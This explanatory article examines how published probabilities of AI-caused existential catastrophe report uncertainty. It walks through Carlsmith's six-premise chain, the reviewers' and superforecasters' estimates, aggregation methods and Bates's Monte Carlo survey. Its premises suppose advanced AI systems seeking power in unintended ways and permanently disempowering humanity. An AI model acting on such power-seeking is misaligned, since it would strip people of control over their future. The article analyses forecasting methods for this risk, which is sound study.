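# How published estimates of existential risk from AI report their uncertainty

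## What can be uncertain about a stated probability?

Researchers, forecasters and company heads have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some authors split the argument for the risk into premises, give each premise a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Others survey AI researchers, run forecasting tournaments or collect predictions on public platforms. People informally call the resulting number p(doom) and usually quote it as a point estimate, a single figure without a range. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list individual figures from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) and note that no standard method exists for calculating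 one.

Almost everyone who gives a probability of existential catastrophe from AI adds that it is very uncertain. This can mean several things, and an estimate can be uncertain in one respect but not in another.

### Credence in an event that happens once

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a coin that someone flips and covers without looking. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the probability of ½ describes the person's knowledge. An AI catastrophe lies in the future, but a 5% credence in one also describes a person's knowledge. It is not an observed frequency, because there is no record of past encounters with advanced AI from which to calculate one.

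Credences are traditionally measured with bets. Someone whose credence in a claim is 5% should regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. But few people have one exact price. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on combining forecasts, describes a person who would bet on a claim at odds of 1:99, would bet against it at 1:9, and would take neither side at odds in between. That person's credence lies between 1% and 10%. The gap may not reflect only doubt about the claim, because a cautious bettor also worries that whoever offers the bet knows something. Bets are also largely unusable for measuring credence in human extinction, because no winner could collect.

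A stated probability of existential catastrophe from AI is hard to check. If a forecaster has assigned 5% to several hundred events, anyone can count whether about one in twenty of them occurred, but that isn't possible for a single event. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that will be some evidence against an estimate of 50%, but it will hardly help distinguish between estimates of 1% and 5%. Readers today can't wait for that outcome, so they depend on what the source discloses about how firm its number is.

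### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

A reader needs to know what event a probability refers to before asking how firm it is. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk as a threat of either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This definition covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as well as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is just the extinction of humanity. One difficulty is that humanity will die out at some point in any case, so the term cannot refer to extinction as such.

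For AI, the main existential outcome other than extinction is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. Grey and Segerie also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. Other writers define the term differently, and *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition.

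There is no general way to convert a probability of one of the three outcomes into a probability of another. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. But a permanent loss of control might kill nobody, and an engineered pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity and leave its long-term potential intact. Dates also make estimates hard to compare. A 10% probability by 2050 is a much stronger claim than a 10% probability at any time, and many of the experts whom Grey and Segerie list give no date.

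### Five meanings of "uncertain"

Even when the outcome and the date are clear, an estimate of 5% doesn't show the personal range, which is the low and high values that one person would put around their own estimate. One researcher who says 5% may regard anything outside 3% to 8% as a mistake, while another may find both 0.5% and 30% quite defensible. Philosophers dispute whether a credence can have a range at all.

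Spread is the distance between different people's estimates, and it is independent of the range each person gives. A group can split into camps that are each confident, or its members can all say 5% with very little conviction. Part of the spread in lists of p(doom) figures presumably arises because the people listed had different outcomes and dates in mind. Some disagreement remains even after people answer the same question and hear each other's arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists argued with superforecasters, people selected for accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

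A group's median estimate is subject to sampling error, because a different sample of people from the same population would have produced a somewhat different median. A confidence interval for the median measures how much it would vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes a chart of the median risk estimate in each group of forecasters, with error bars showing 95% bootstrap intervals. To make a bootstrap interval, an analyst draws many new samples at random from the existing answers, recomputes the median each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

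Readers can easily mistake such bars for a measure of disagreement. If a million people gave answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the median would be about 50% and its confidence interval a fraction of a percentage point wide, even though almost no two people agreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, warns of a similar misreading of one of its own charts. The band around the 2023 forecast of human-level AI is thinner than the 2022 band because more people answered, and individual predictions had not converged. Confidence intervals also leave out the error from an unrepresentative sample, which van der Bles and colleagues point out is harder to quantify than sampling variation and may well be larger.

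A stated probability can also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how probable various AI milestones were by given years, and asked the other half in which year each milestone would reach a given probability. The two forms should produce the same forecast, but for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away under one form and 17 under the other. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment on existential risk from AI in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was asked. A person's range of 3% to 8% would mean little if another form of the question would have led them to answer one in a million.

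The effect of a question's wording can be isolated only by randomly assigning different wordings within one group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to an adapted version of a question from the researchers' survey. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% bin, while the researchers' median was 5%. The audience's question included an extra parenthetical, but the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from bins instead of writing a number, and answered after more than two years of further AI progress. The two medians therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to wording.

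The last meaning is weakness of the evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues separate direct uncertainty, which is about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the knowledge behind it. In their coin example, the person who supplied the coin might be a trickster. Someone who suspects a trick but has no idea which side it favours will still say ½, as they would for an ordinary coin, but looking at both faces could make them certain of the outcome. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link equally strong for both. The category does not measure the size of the danger, and according to van der Bles and colleagues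 the scheme has caused considerable public confusion.

### Three experts and three averages

Combining several experts' answers into one number can hide how much those answers differ. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 50% for the same outcome by the same date. The median is 5%, and the mean is 18.7%.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three answers become odds of 1/99, 1/19 and 1. Their product is 1/1,881, and the cube root of that is about 0.081. Dividing 0.081 by 1.081 converts the odds back into a probability of about 7.5%.

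All three calculations are correct, and the largest result is nearly four times the smallest. The table shows what happens to each when the experts give different answers.

| The three answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 99% | 5% | 35% | 27.3% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 0%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

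The median is the same in every row. A reader who sees only "5%" cannot tell whether the experts were unanimous or one of them thought catastrophe as likely as not, or nearly certain. The mean responds to the high answer, but it barely changes if the low answer is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, and answers of 18%, 18% and 20% would have produced the same 18.7%. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero makes the result zero. None of the three experts gave 18.7% or 7.5% as an answer.

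Which average is best remains in dispute. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean, partly for its consistency. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds then assigns about 32.5% to each event, for a total of about 97%, whereas the means add up to 100%. The essay also argues that the mean is appropriate when one expert is right and nobody knows which. Critics object that the mean discards what a well-informed sceptic knows. One of them reports that on Metaculus, a prediction platform, both the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions. That is decent evidence for questions that resolve, but it seems a much weaker guide to an unprecedented event to which some people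 assign one chance in a million.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe had put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly 0. An analyst who wants the geometric mean of odds has to drop those seven people or replace their zeros with some small number, and the choice of number affects the answer. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the theory, covers both families of averages and pooling through imprecise probabilities, which can give the group a set of values instead of a single value.

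An average of experts' probabilities cannot show the range each expert would have given if asked, or whether an expert who said 50% had much better evidence than one who said 1%.

### Five questions for a published estimate

Readers can see these uncertainties only if the source collected and published information about them. The same five questions apply to a philosopher's report, a survey and a prediction platform.

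1. Does the source keep measured inputs apart from judgment? A measured input is a quantity taken from observation or experiment, such as a test result or an incident count. A judgment is a value that a person supplies because no measurement fixes it. Once an author has multiplied the two together, the product gives no sign of how much rests on each.
2. Does each person give a range? If not, a firm 5% and a tentative 5% look alike.
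3. Does the source show how far people disagree? Quartiles or a plot of the answers will do this. A confidence interval of the median will not.
4. Does the source test the effect of wording and of aggregation? For wording, that means putting different versions to random parts of the same group. For aggregation, it means reporting more than one average, or at least explaining the choice.
5. Does the source publish the individual answers? With the answers in hand, a reader can compute any average and look for clusters and outliers. Grilo could count the zeros only because the tournament's individual forecasts were available.

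## How do premise-by-premise reports state their uncertainty?

In a premise chain, the probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier steps being true. The product of these probabilities is therefore the probability that every step holds. Readers can see which steps make the product high or low and put in their own numbers.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of six premises that ends in existential catastrophe by 2070. The report covers only misaligned AI that seeks power, meaning systems that try to gain or keep power over people in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. It leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing AI systems that work as designed.

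The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy (advanced capability), they make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and they model what gaining power would do for them (strategic awareness). His premises and credences, paraphrased, are:

1. APS systems will be technically achievable and affordable by 2070: 65%.
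2. The incentives to build them will be strong: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65%.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
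6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of Carlsmith's credences is 52% after premise 2, 20.8% after premise 3, 13.5% after premise 4, 5.4% after premise 5 and 5.1% after the last premise, which he reports as about 5%. The intermediate products are also estimates, so he gives a probability of about 13.5% that the first four premises all hold and misaligned AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by this route.

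All six credences are judgments, based on very different amounts of work. The 65% for premise 1 comes from a forecast of AI progress that the report doesn't set out. Premise 3 has the longest explanation, much of it about why the question is hard. Carlsmith gives premise 6 the highest credence, 95%, even though he writes that he hasn't thought about it very much.

### A range in a footnote

In the report's introduction, Carlsmith calls the 5% a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", and in the section with the credences he asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly. He gives a range in a footnote, where using low-end and high-end values for all the premises produced totals between about 1% and about 40%. When he quoted the same footnote to readers of his draft, the low end was about 0.1%, so the bottom of the range is in some doubt. He adds in the footnote that his central estimate moves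 between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

The wider range shows how much the estimate changes if the probabilities for all the premises are wrong in the same direction. The narrower range is closer to a test of repeatability, since the same person might give an answer ten times larger on another day. He doesn't say how likely either range is to contain the right answer.

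The report does not list the low and high values for each premise, so readers can't tell which premise contributes most to the width of the overall range. In another footnote, Carlsmith says he "played around a bit" with a rough model that sampled from high and low values in Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with ranges. He gives no figures for the result, but says that sampling narrows the range a bit and misses some of the correlations between premises.

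Some early readers took the 5% to be firmer than he intended. When one objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed very high, he replied by quoting the footnote. He said he was open to 5% being too low or too high, and that he might give the range more prominence in the main text. Another reader, after a similar exchange, conceded having overestimated how robust the numbers were meant to be. The version with the 2022 revision still has the range in a footnote.

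A range around 5% would not cover several of Carlsmith's other caveats. He doesn't think the premises are precise enough for the kind of forecasting prediction markets do, and he notes that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He also calls the total a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled. In the discussion of the draft, he gave only a looser limit, saying he didn't see the most salient exceptions making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

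Carlsmith raises two further doubts about his estimate. The people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, who, like him, are heavily selected for being worried about it, and this could make his estimate too high. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future of this general type usually turn out wrong. He says he has tried "hazily" to incorporate these doubts into his probabilities. The 5% therefore already includes some correction for them, of unknown size, so a reader who lowers it again for the same reasons may be correcting twice.

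### The revision of May 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note appears in the abstract, in the introduction and at the start of the section on probabilities, but it gives no new credences for the premises. The text still has the six credences from 2021, which multiply to 5%. Carlsmith used the 2021 credences again in 2023, when he compared his views with those of outside forecasters.

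To reach 10% by changing only one premise, he would have had to raise premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to at least 78%. Complete certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about premise 2, 4 or 6 would also leave it below 10%. He may instead have raised the probabilities of several premises a little, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the chain. The main advantage of a premise chain is that readers can see where an estimate comes from, and they can't see that when a new total comes without new probabilities for the premises.

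The revision also gave no new range. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 35%, both of which were already within the range in the old footnote.

### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft and give their own probability estimates. Twelve allowed publication, two of them anonymously, and Carlsmith put their numbers in a public table with links to the full reviews. An economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this form. The reviewers' overall probabilities run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The highest is almost four million times the lowest. This spread shows how far apart people can be after reading the same report, but it does not represent any wider population, because Open Philanthropy picked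 the reviewers for their comments.

Later, 21 superforecasters worked through the same premises for the forecasting company Good Judgment. The table below compares all these answers. The reviewers' ranges for individual premises exclude Soares, who used a different set of steps.

| | Original report, 2021 | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
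|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 10% to 95% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | well below 1% to 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | well below 0.1% to 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
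| Product of the six | 5.1% | | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability as given | about 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 0.3% | 1% |

The probabilities given for each premise show disagreements that are not visible in a list of p(doom) figures. The philosopher David Wallace and one of the anonymous reviewers both reached an overall estimate of 2%. Wallace gave 10% to anyone building APS systems by 2070 and 95% to trillion-dollar damage if the first three premises held, while the anonymous reviewer gave 90% to the first and 10% to the second. A sudden advance in AI capability should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a great deal and the other reviewer's hardly at all.

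Small disagreements about individual premises can also multiply into a large difference in the total. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same credences as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his credences for the other three were each lower by a factor of about two to three. His total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

Apart from a few inequality signs, the table lists a single number for each reviewer on each premise, with no range, so readers can't tell whether Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3 is a firm conviction or the middle of a wide range. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did the same exercise in the Alignment Newsletter, choosing his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided his number for premise 4 was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny relative to the overall uncertainty, but didn't say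 how large that uncertainty was.

### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to have superforecasters review a report by Open Philanthropy's own analyst. The 21 forecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts, first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters added their judgments there, and everyone could update their forecasts until a final round in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

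The forecasters' final estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and far lower on the last three. Some of that gap comes from premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which isn't a prediction about events. In the first round, forecasters' probabilities for it ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith later said that he regards this premise as largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If the final median for premise 6 had been his 95% instead of 40%, the product of the six medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%. The product combines moral uncertainty with uncertainty about how machines will behave, and doesn't show how much comes from each.

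A public spreadsheet lists every forecaster's first-round answers, and 17 of the 21 also published written reviews. Their overall probabilities range from practically zero to 15%. The imprecision Carlsmith warned of affected these numbers. One forecaster gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Another put the overall probability at "20% or around 0%". Carlsmith replaced several of a third forecaster's answers of 0.01% with phrases such as "Well below .5%", because he thought the written review called for different answers. Readers can check these adjustments only because the individual answers are public. For the final round, the spreadsheet gives only the medians.

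Good Judgment also asked its forecasters some questions outside the chain. Their median probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 was 40%, half of what they gave for APS systems by the same date. The two answers can both be right because the definitions differ, although Carlsmith wondered whether that difference justified so large a gap. Assuming AGI by 2070, the forecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, compared with 1% from the questions about the chain. This comparison is only suggestive because the deadlines and wording differ.

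### Why the medians do not multiply to 1%

The six final medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall probability is 1%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two people consider an argument with two steps. One gives each step 90% and the other gives each step 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and the two averages multiply to 25%. But the first person's overall probability is 81% and the second person's is 1%, which average to 41%.

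The difference arises because the person who gives a high probability for one step also gives a high probability for the other. For two steps, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far people's answers to the two steps rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.16, so the average of the products is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If instead one person said 90% and 10% while the other said 10% and 90%, the averages would still be 50% and their product 25%, but the covariance would be −0.16 and each person's total would be 9%.

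Good Judgment used medians, for which no such simple formula exists, but multiplying the medians for each step can also give a different result from the median of people's own totals. Suppose three people give two steps probabilities of 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two again gives 25%. The three people's own totals are 45%, 45% and 1%, so the median total is 45%. If they had instead given 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%, the median for each step would still be 50%, but the median total would be 9%.

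In real data, too, the product of the median premise probabilities can be higher or lower than the median overall probability. The September 2022 medians multiply to 0.9%, three times the median overall probability of 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen by about three quarters and the median overall probability had tripled, leaving the product at a fifth of the overall figure. Readers would conclude that discussion had made the forecasters less worried if they saw only the premises, but more worried if they saw only the totals. The spreadsheet doesn't include the individual final forecasts, so outsiders can't work out which answers produced this result or how much the additional forecasters contributed.

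A person's overall estimate may also differ from the product of their credences in the premises. Most of the first-round totals match the product of the forecaster's six credences, but one forecaster gave 5% overall with credences that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with credences that multiply to 0.4%. They may have judged the conclusion directly or understood the final question more broadly than the premises.

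The safest group figure from a premise chain is an average of the individual totals. The median for each premise is still useful for showing where the group differs from the author. But multiplying those medians gives the estimate of someone who holds the middle view on every premise, and there may be no such person in the group.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Several critics argue that a chain of premises gives too low a total, even when all the estimates come from one person. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple stage fallacy, and Carlsmith describes three ways it can arise. People may fail to properly imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may avoid very high probabilities, so that each added premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, which is why Carlsmith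 calls his estimate a lower bound.

If the credence in each premise stays the same, adding premises lowers the total. Someone who gives every premise 60% gets 4.7% from six premises and 21.6% from three. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence. Splitting a premise in two should leave the total unchanged if people raise their credences in the parts accordingly, but the critics doubt that people do.

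Soares's estimate illustrates how much the total can depend on the way an argument is divided. He replaced Carlsmith's six premises with three steps and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of about 77%. He also argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If civilisation responds incompetently, it can fail even when the technical problem is only moderately hard, and it will waste any early warnings, so one cause makes several premises true together. But Soares also expects APS systems sooner than Carlsmith does and thinks the problem is harder to solve, so his high total is not evidence that using six premises made Carlsmith's total low.

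Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report and whose own estimate was 30%, objected to framing the question around avoiding a catastrophe, because he thought this leads readers to ask how likely some particular system is to disempower humanity. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which no one deploys such a system. If that state is hard to reach, he argued, very high credences in some of the premises may be right, even though they will feel overconfident to the person assigning them. Carlsmith agreed that the report could include more on the need for such a state, but thought that estimating the probability of a good future in general would be too broad, since it would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

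Carlsmith replies that the alternatives have biases too. Compressing the argument into one or two premises can hide how many things must go wrong, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. A forecaster who joined the discussion of the draft argued similarly that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that listing the necessary steps corrects for this. A long list of separate routes to disaster, each not too improbable, can mislead in the other direction.

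Carlsmith also tried to check his answer by reformulating the argument in an appendix. He uses three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, and also restates the argument in positive terms, as the probability that things will go well. The totals agree with the original to within rounding. But he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and had become used to thinking in six premises, so agreement was almost guaranteed. He doesn't claim that the exercise does much to remove the bias.

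The reviews provide slightly better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who raised the same worry, gave 65% overall, while his six credences multiply to 44%. The two superforecasters with the largest mismatches also gave totals well above their products, as the critics predict, though another gave 12% with credences that multiply to 16%. Good Judgment's survey asked each forecaster whether multiplying gave a different result from estimating the conclusion directly. This is a sensible check, but someone who has just done the multiplication can hardly forget the result. A proper test would randomly assign people either three or six premises and compare their totals. Every superforecaster answered the same six, so their answers don't show how large the bias is.

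### Later premise chains

Two more recent papers use formal decompositions, but neither offers a new estimate with a range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities and sets out illustrative scenarios, each with values for the components and a total that readers can compare with a public figure's stated view. In the scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", the components are 50%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and the total is 0.01%, shown beside computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. Unlike Carlsmith's total, this one is not the product of its components, which would be only 0.00005%.

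Different sets of components could produce the same total, so the match with LeCun's figure does not mean that he holds those four credences. The range across scenarios reflects the spread between people, translated into components they did not supply, rather than anyone's doubt about their own number. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes calibrating these values as a daunting task and then examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

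*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of an existential outcome without assigning numbers to its terms. Let C be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let E be the occurrence of at least one of three existential outcomes. The probability of E is the probability that E and C both happen plus the probability that E happens without C. The first term equals the probability of C multiplied by the probability of E given C. This follows from the rules of probability and does not require the events to be independent. The paper states that the expression is not a numerical estimate, so most of the questions about ranges and disagreement do not apply to it.

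A chain like Carlsmith's omits the second term, which covers existential outcomes that occur without the specified catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires misaligned systems to do something like a trillion dollars of damage, so neither his 5% estimate nor his range of 1% to 40% would include a slow loss of control without such an episode.

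## What happens when ranges are multiplied through the premises?

An author unsure about every premise in a chain can give each one a range and work out what the ranges imply for the total. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation. The author assigns each premise a distribution showing how plausible each possible probability is. A computer then draws a random value for each premise from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how much the total could vary. Carlsmith tried a rough version on his own premises but gave no figures.

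Suppose an argument has two premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. A simulation that draws the two probabilities independently and multiplies them will produce 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The mean of these results is also 25%, but the median is 9%.

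The mean of the product stays the same because independent draws have zero covariance. The median falls because low values shrink the product by a larger factor than high values increase it. Replacing 50% with 10% divides the product by five, whereas replacing it with 90% less than doubles it. With six premises, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. More than half of that mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which every premise gets 90%.

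These results depend on drawing the values independently. If the two premises always have the same value, the mean rises to 41%, as it did for the two people in the earlier example.

### Forty-two answers and 5,000 simulated chains

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, applied this kind of simulation to Carlsmith's chain. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming someone builds AGI. The Future Fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. Open Philanthropy later awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own 2023 contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

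The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between high estimates of the number of alien civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. They collected published estimates of each factor in the calculation, then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them together.

No comparable collection of estimates existed for the Future Fund's question, so Bates surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's chain but assumed that AGI would be invented and dropped the 2070 deadline. Bates also added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task, to separate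 loss of control from misuse.

| Each premise assumes the ones above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
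| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Apart from the products, these averages are geometric means of odds, which can't handle answers of 0% or 100%. Bates changed those answers to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

Bates deliberately did not let respondents give a range, planning to build the distributions from the spread of their answers. Some respondents said a single number misrepresented their view. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked one answer at random for each of the six premises and multiplied them together, so one product could combine answers from six different people.

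The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, was the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%, and that people who worry about AI risk overestimate it because they expect high and low values to cancel out. Bates recommends that funders plan separately for a high-risk and a low-risk world and spend more on finding out which one we are in. Bates doesn't call the risk negligible, and the essay covers only loss of control.

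In Bates's checks, 35% to 40% of the products fell below 3% when the simulation used only the self-described experts' answers, and also when it used adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. When every input stayed within 1% of Carlsmith's credences, the simulation gave almost exactly his overall estimate. The checks are good evidence that widely scattered inputs produce many low products. They don't settle whether the scatter of survey answers is a sensible measure of uncertainty, or which average of the products to use.

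### Which average to act on

The fall in the total from 18.7% before the simulation to 1.6% after it depends on averaging with geometric means of odds. With arithmetic means, the total is 9.74% before and 9.65% after, and even that small difference comes from skipped questions and random sampling. As in the two-premise case, using ranges doesn't change the mean, so the simulation isn't needed to calculate it.

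Bates argues that means mislead, using an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but an empty sky should surprise nobody because there is an even chance that no civilisations exist.

Several commenters on the essay replied that this works for a number of civilisations but not for a probability. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%, because that is how often it would happen if the process were repeated many times. On this reading, the simulation's own output also rules out 1.6%, because if there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

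The same point applies to a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11 and lead you to turn down a good bet. The median has a similar weakness as a guide to action, because it would stay the same if every product above it doubled, even though the expected harm would be much greater.

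Bates answered that every average throws away information, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts from different people. That default has some support, but the essay's headline figure of 1.6% then depends on treating the 5,000 products as forecasts, and half of the forecasts being below 3% doesn't mean there is an even chance that the true risk is below 3%. The essay's claim about low-risk worlds depends on treating the products as equally likely possible worlds, in which case their mean is the overall probability. The objection therefore succeeds against the headline figure, because the simulation, taken at face value, implies a probability of nearly 10%.

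Bates's claim that the distribution can matter for decisions is better supported. In the comments, Bates described a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that one bad electrician wired some of the local houses, which have a 50% risk, and that the others have a 1% risk. The owner's overall probability hasn't changed, but it is now very useful to find out who wired the house, because the owner of a 50% house should rewire it or sell, and the owner of a 1% house can save money on insurance.

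### Disagreement treated as doubt

The house example works because the two levels of risk correspond to a fact that the owner can look up, whereas the survey answers correspond to no such fact. One commenter described two respondents who would both say 50%. The first thinks that survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The second thinks that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and has no idea which. The simulation would give the same results whether everyone surveyed was like the first respondent or like the second.

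The simulation could also understate uncertainty. If all 42 people had answered 50% to every premise while considering anything from 10% to 90% defensible, all 5,000 products would have been 1.6%, and the simulation would have shown no uncertainty.

Another commenter pointed out that any probability can be split into "worlds" in many ways. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. These splits suggest very different policies. Choosing between those policies requires knowing what distinguishes the worlds and whether anyone can influence it, and a spread of opinions doesn't provide that information.

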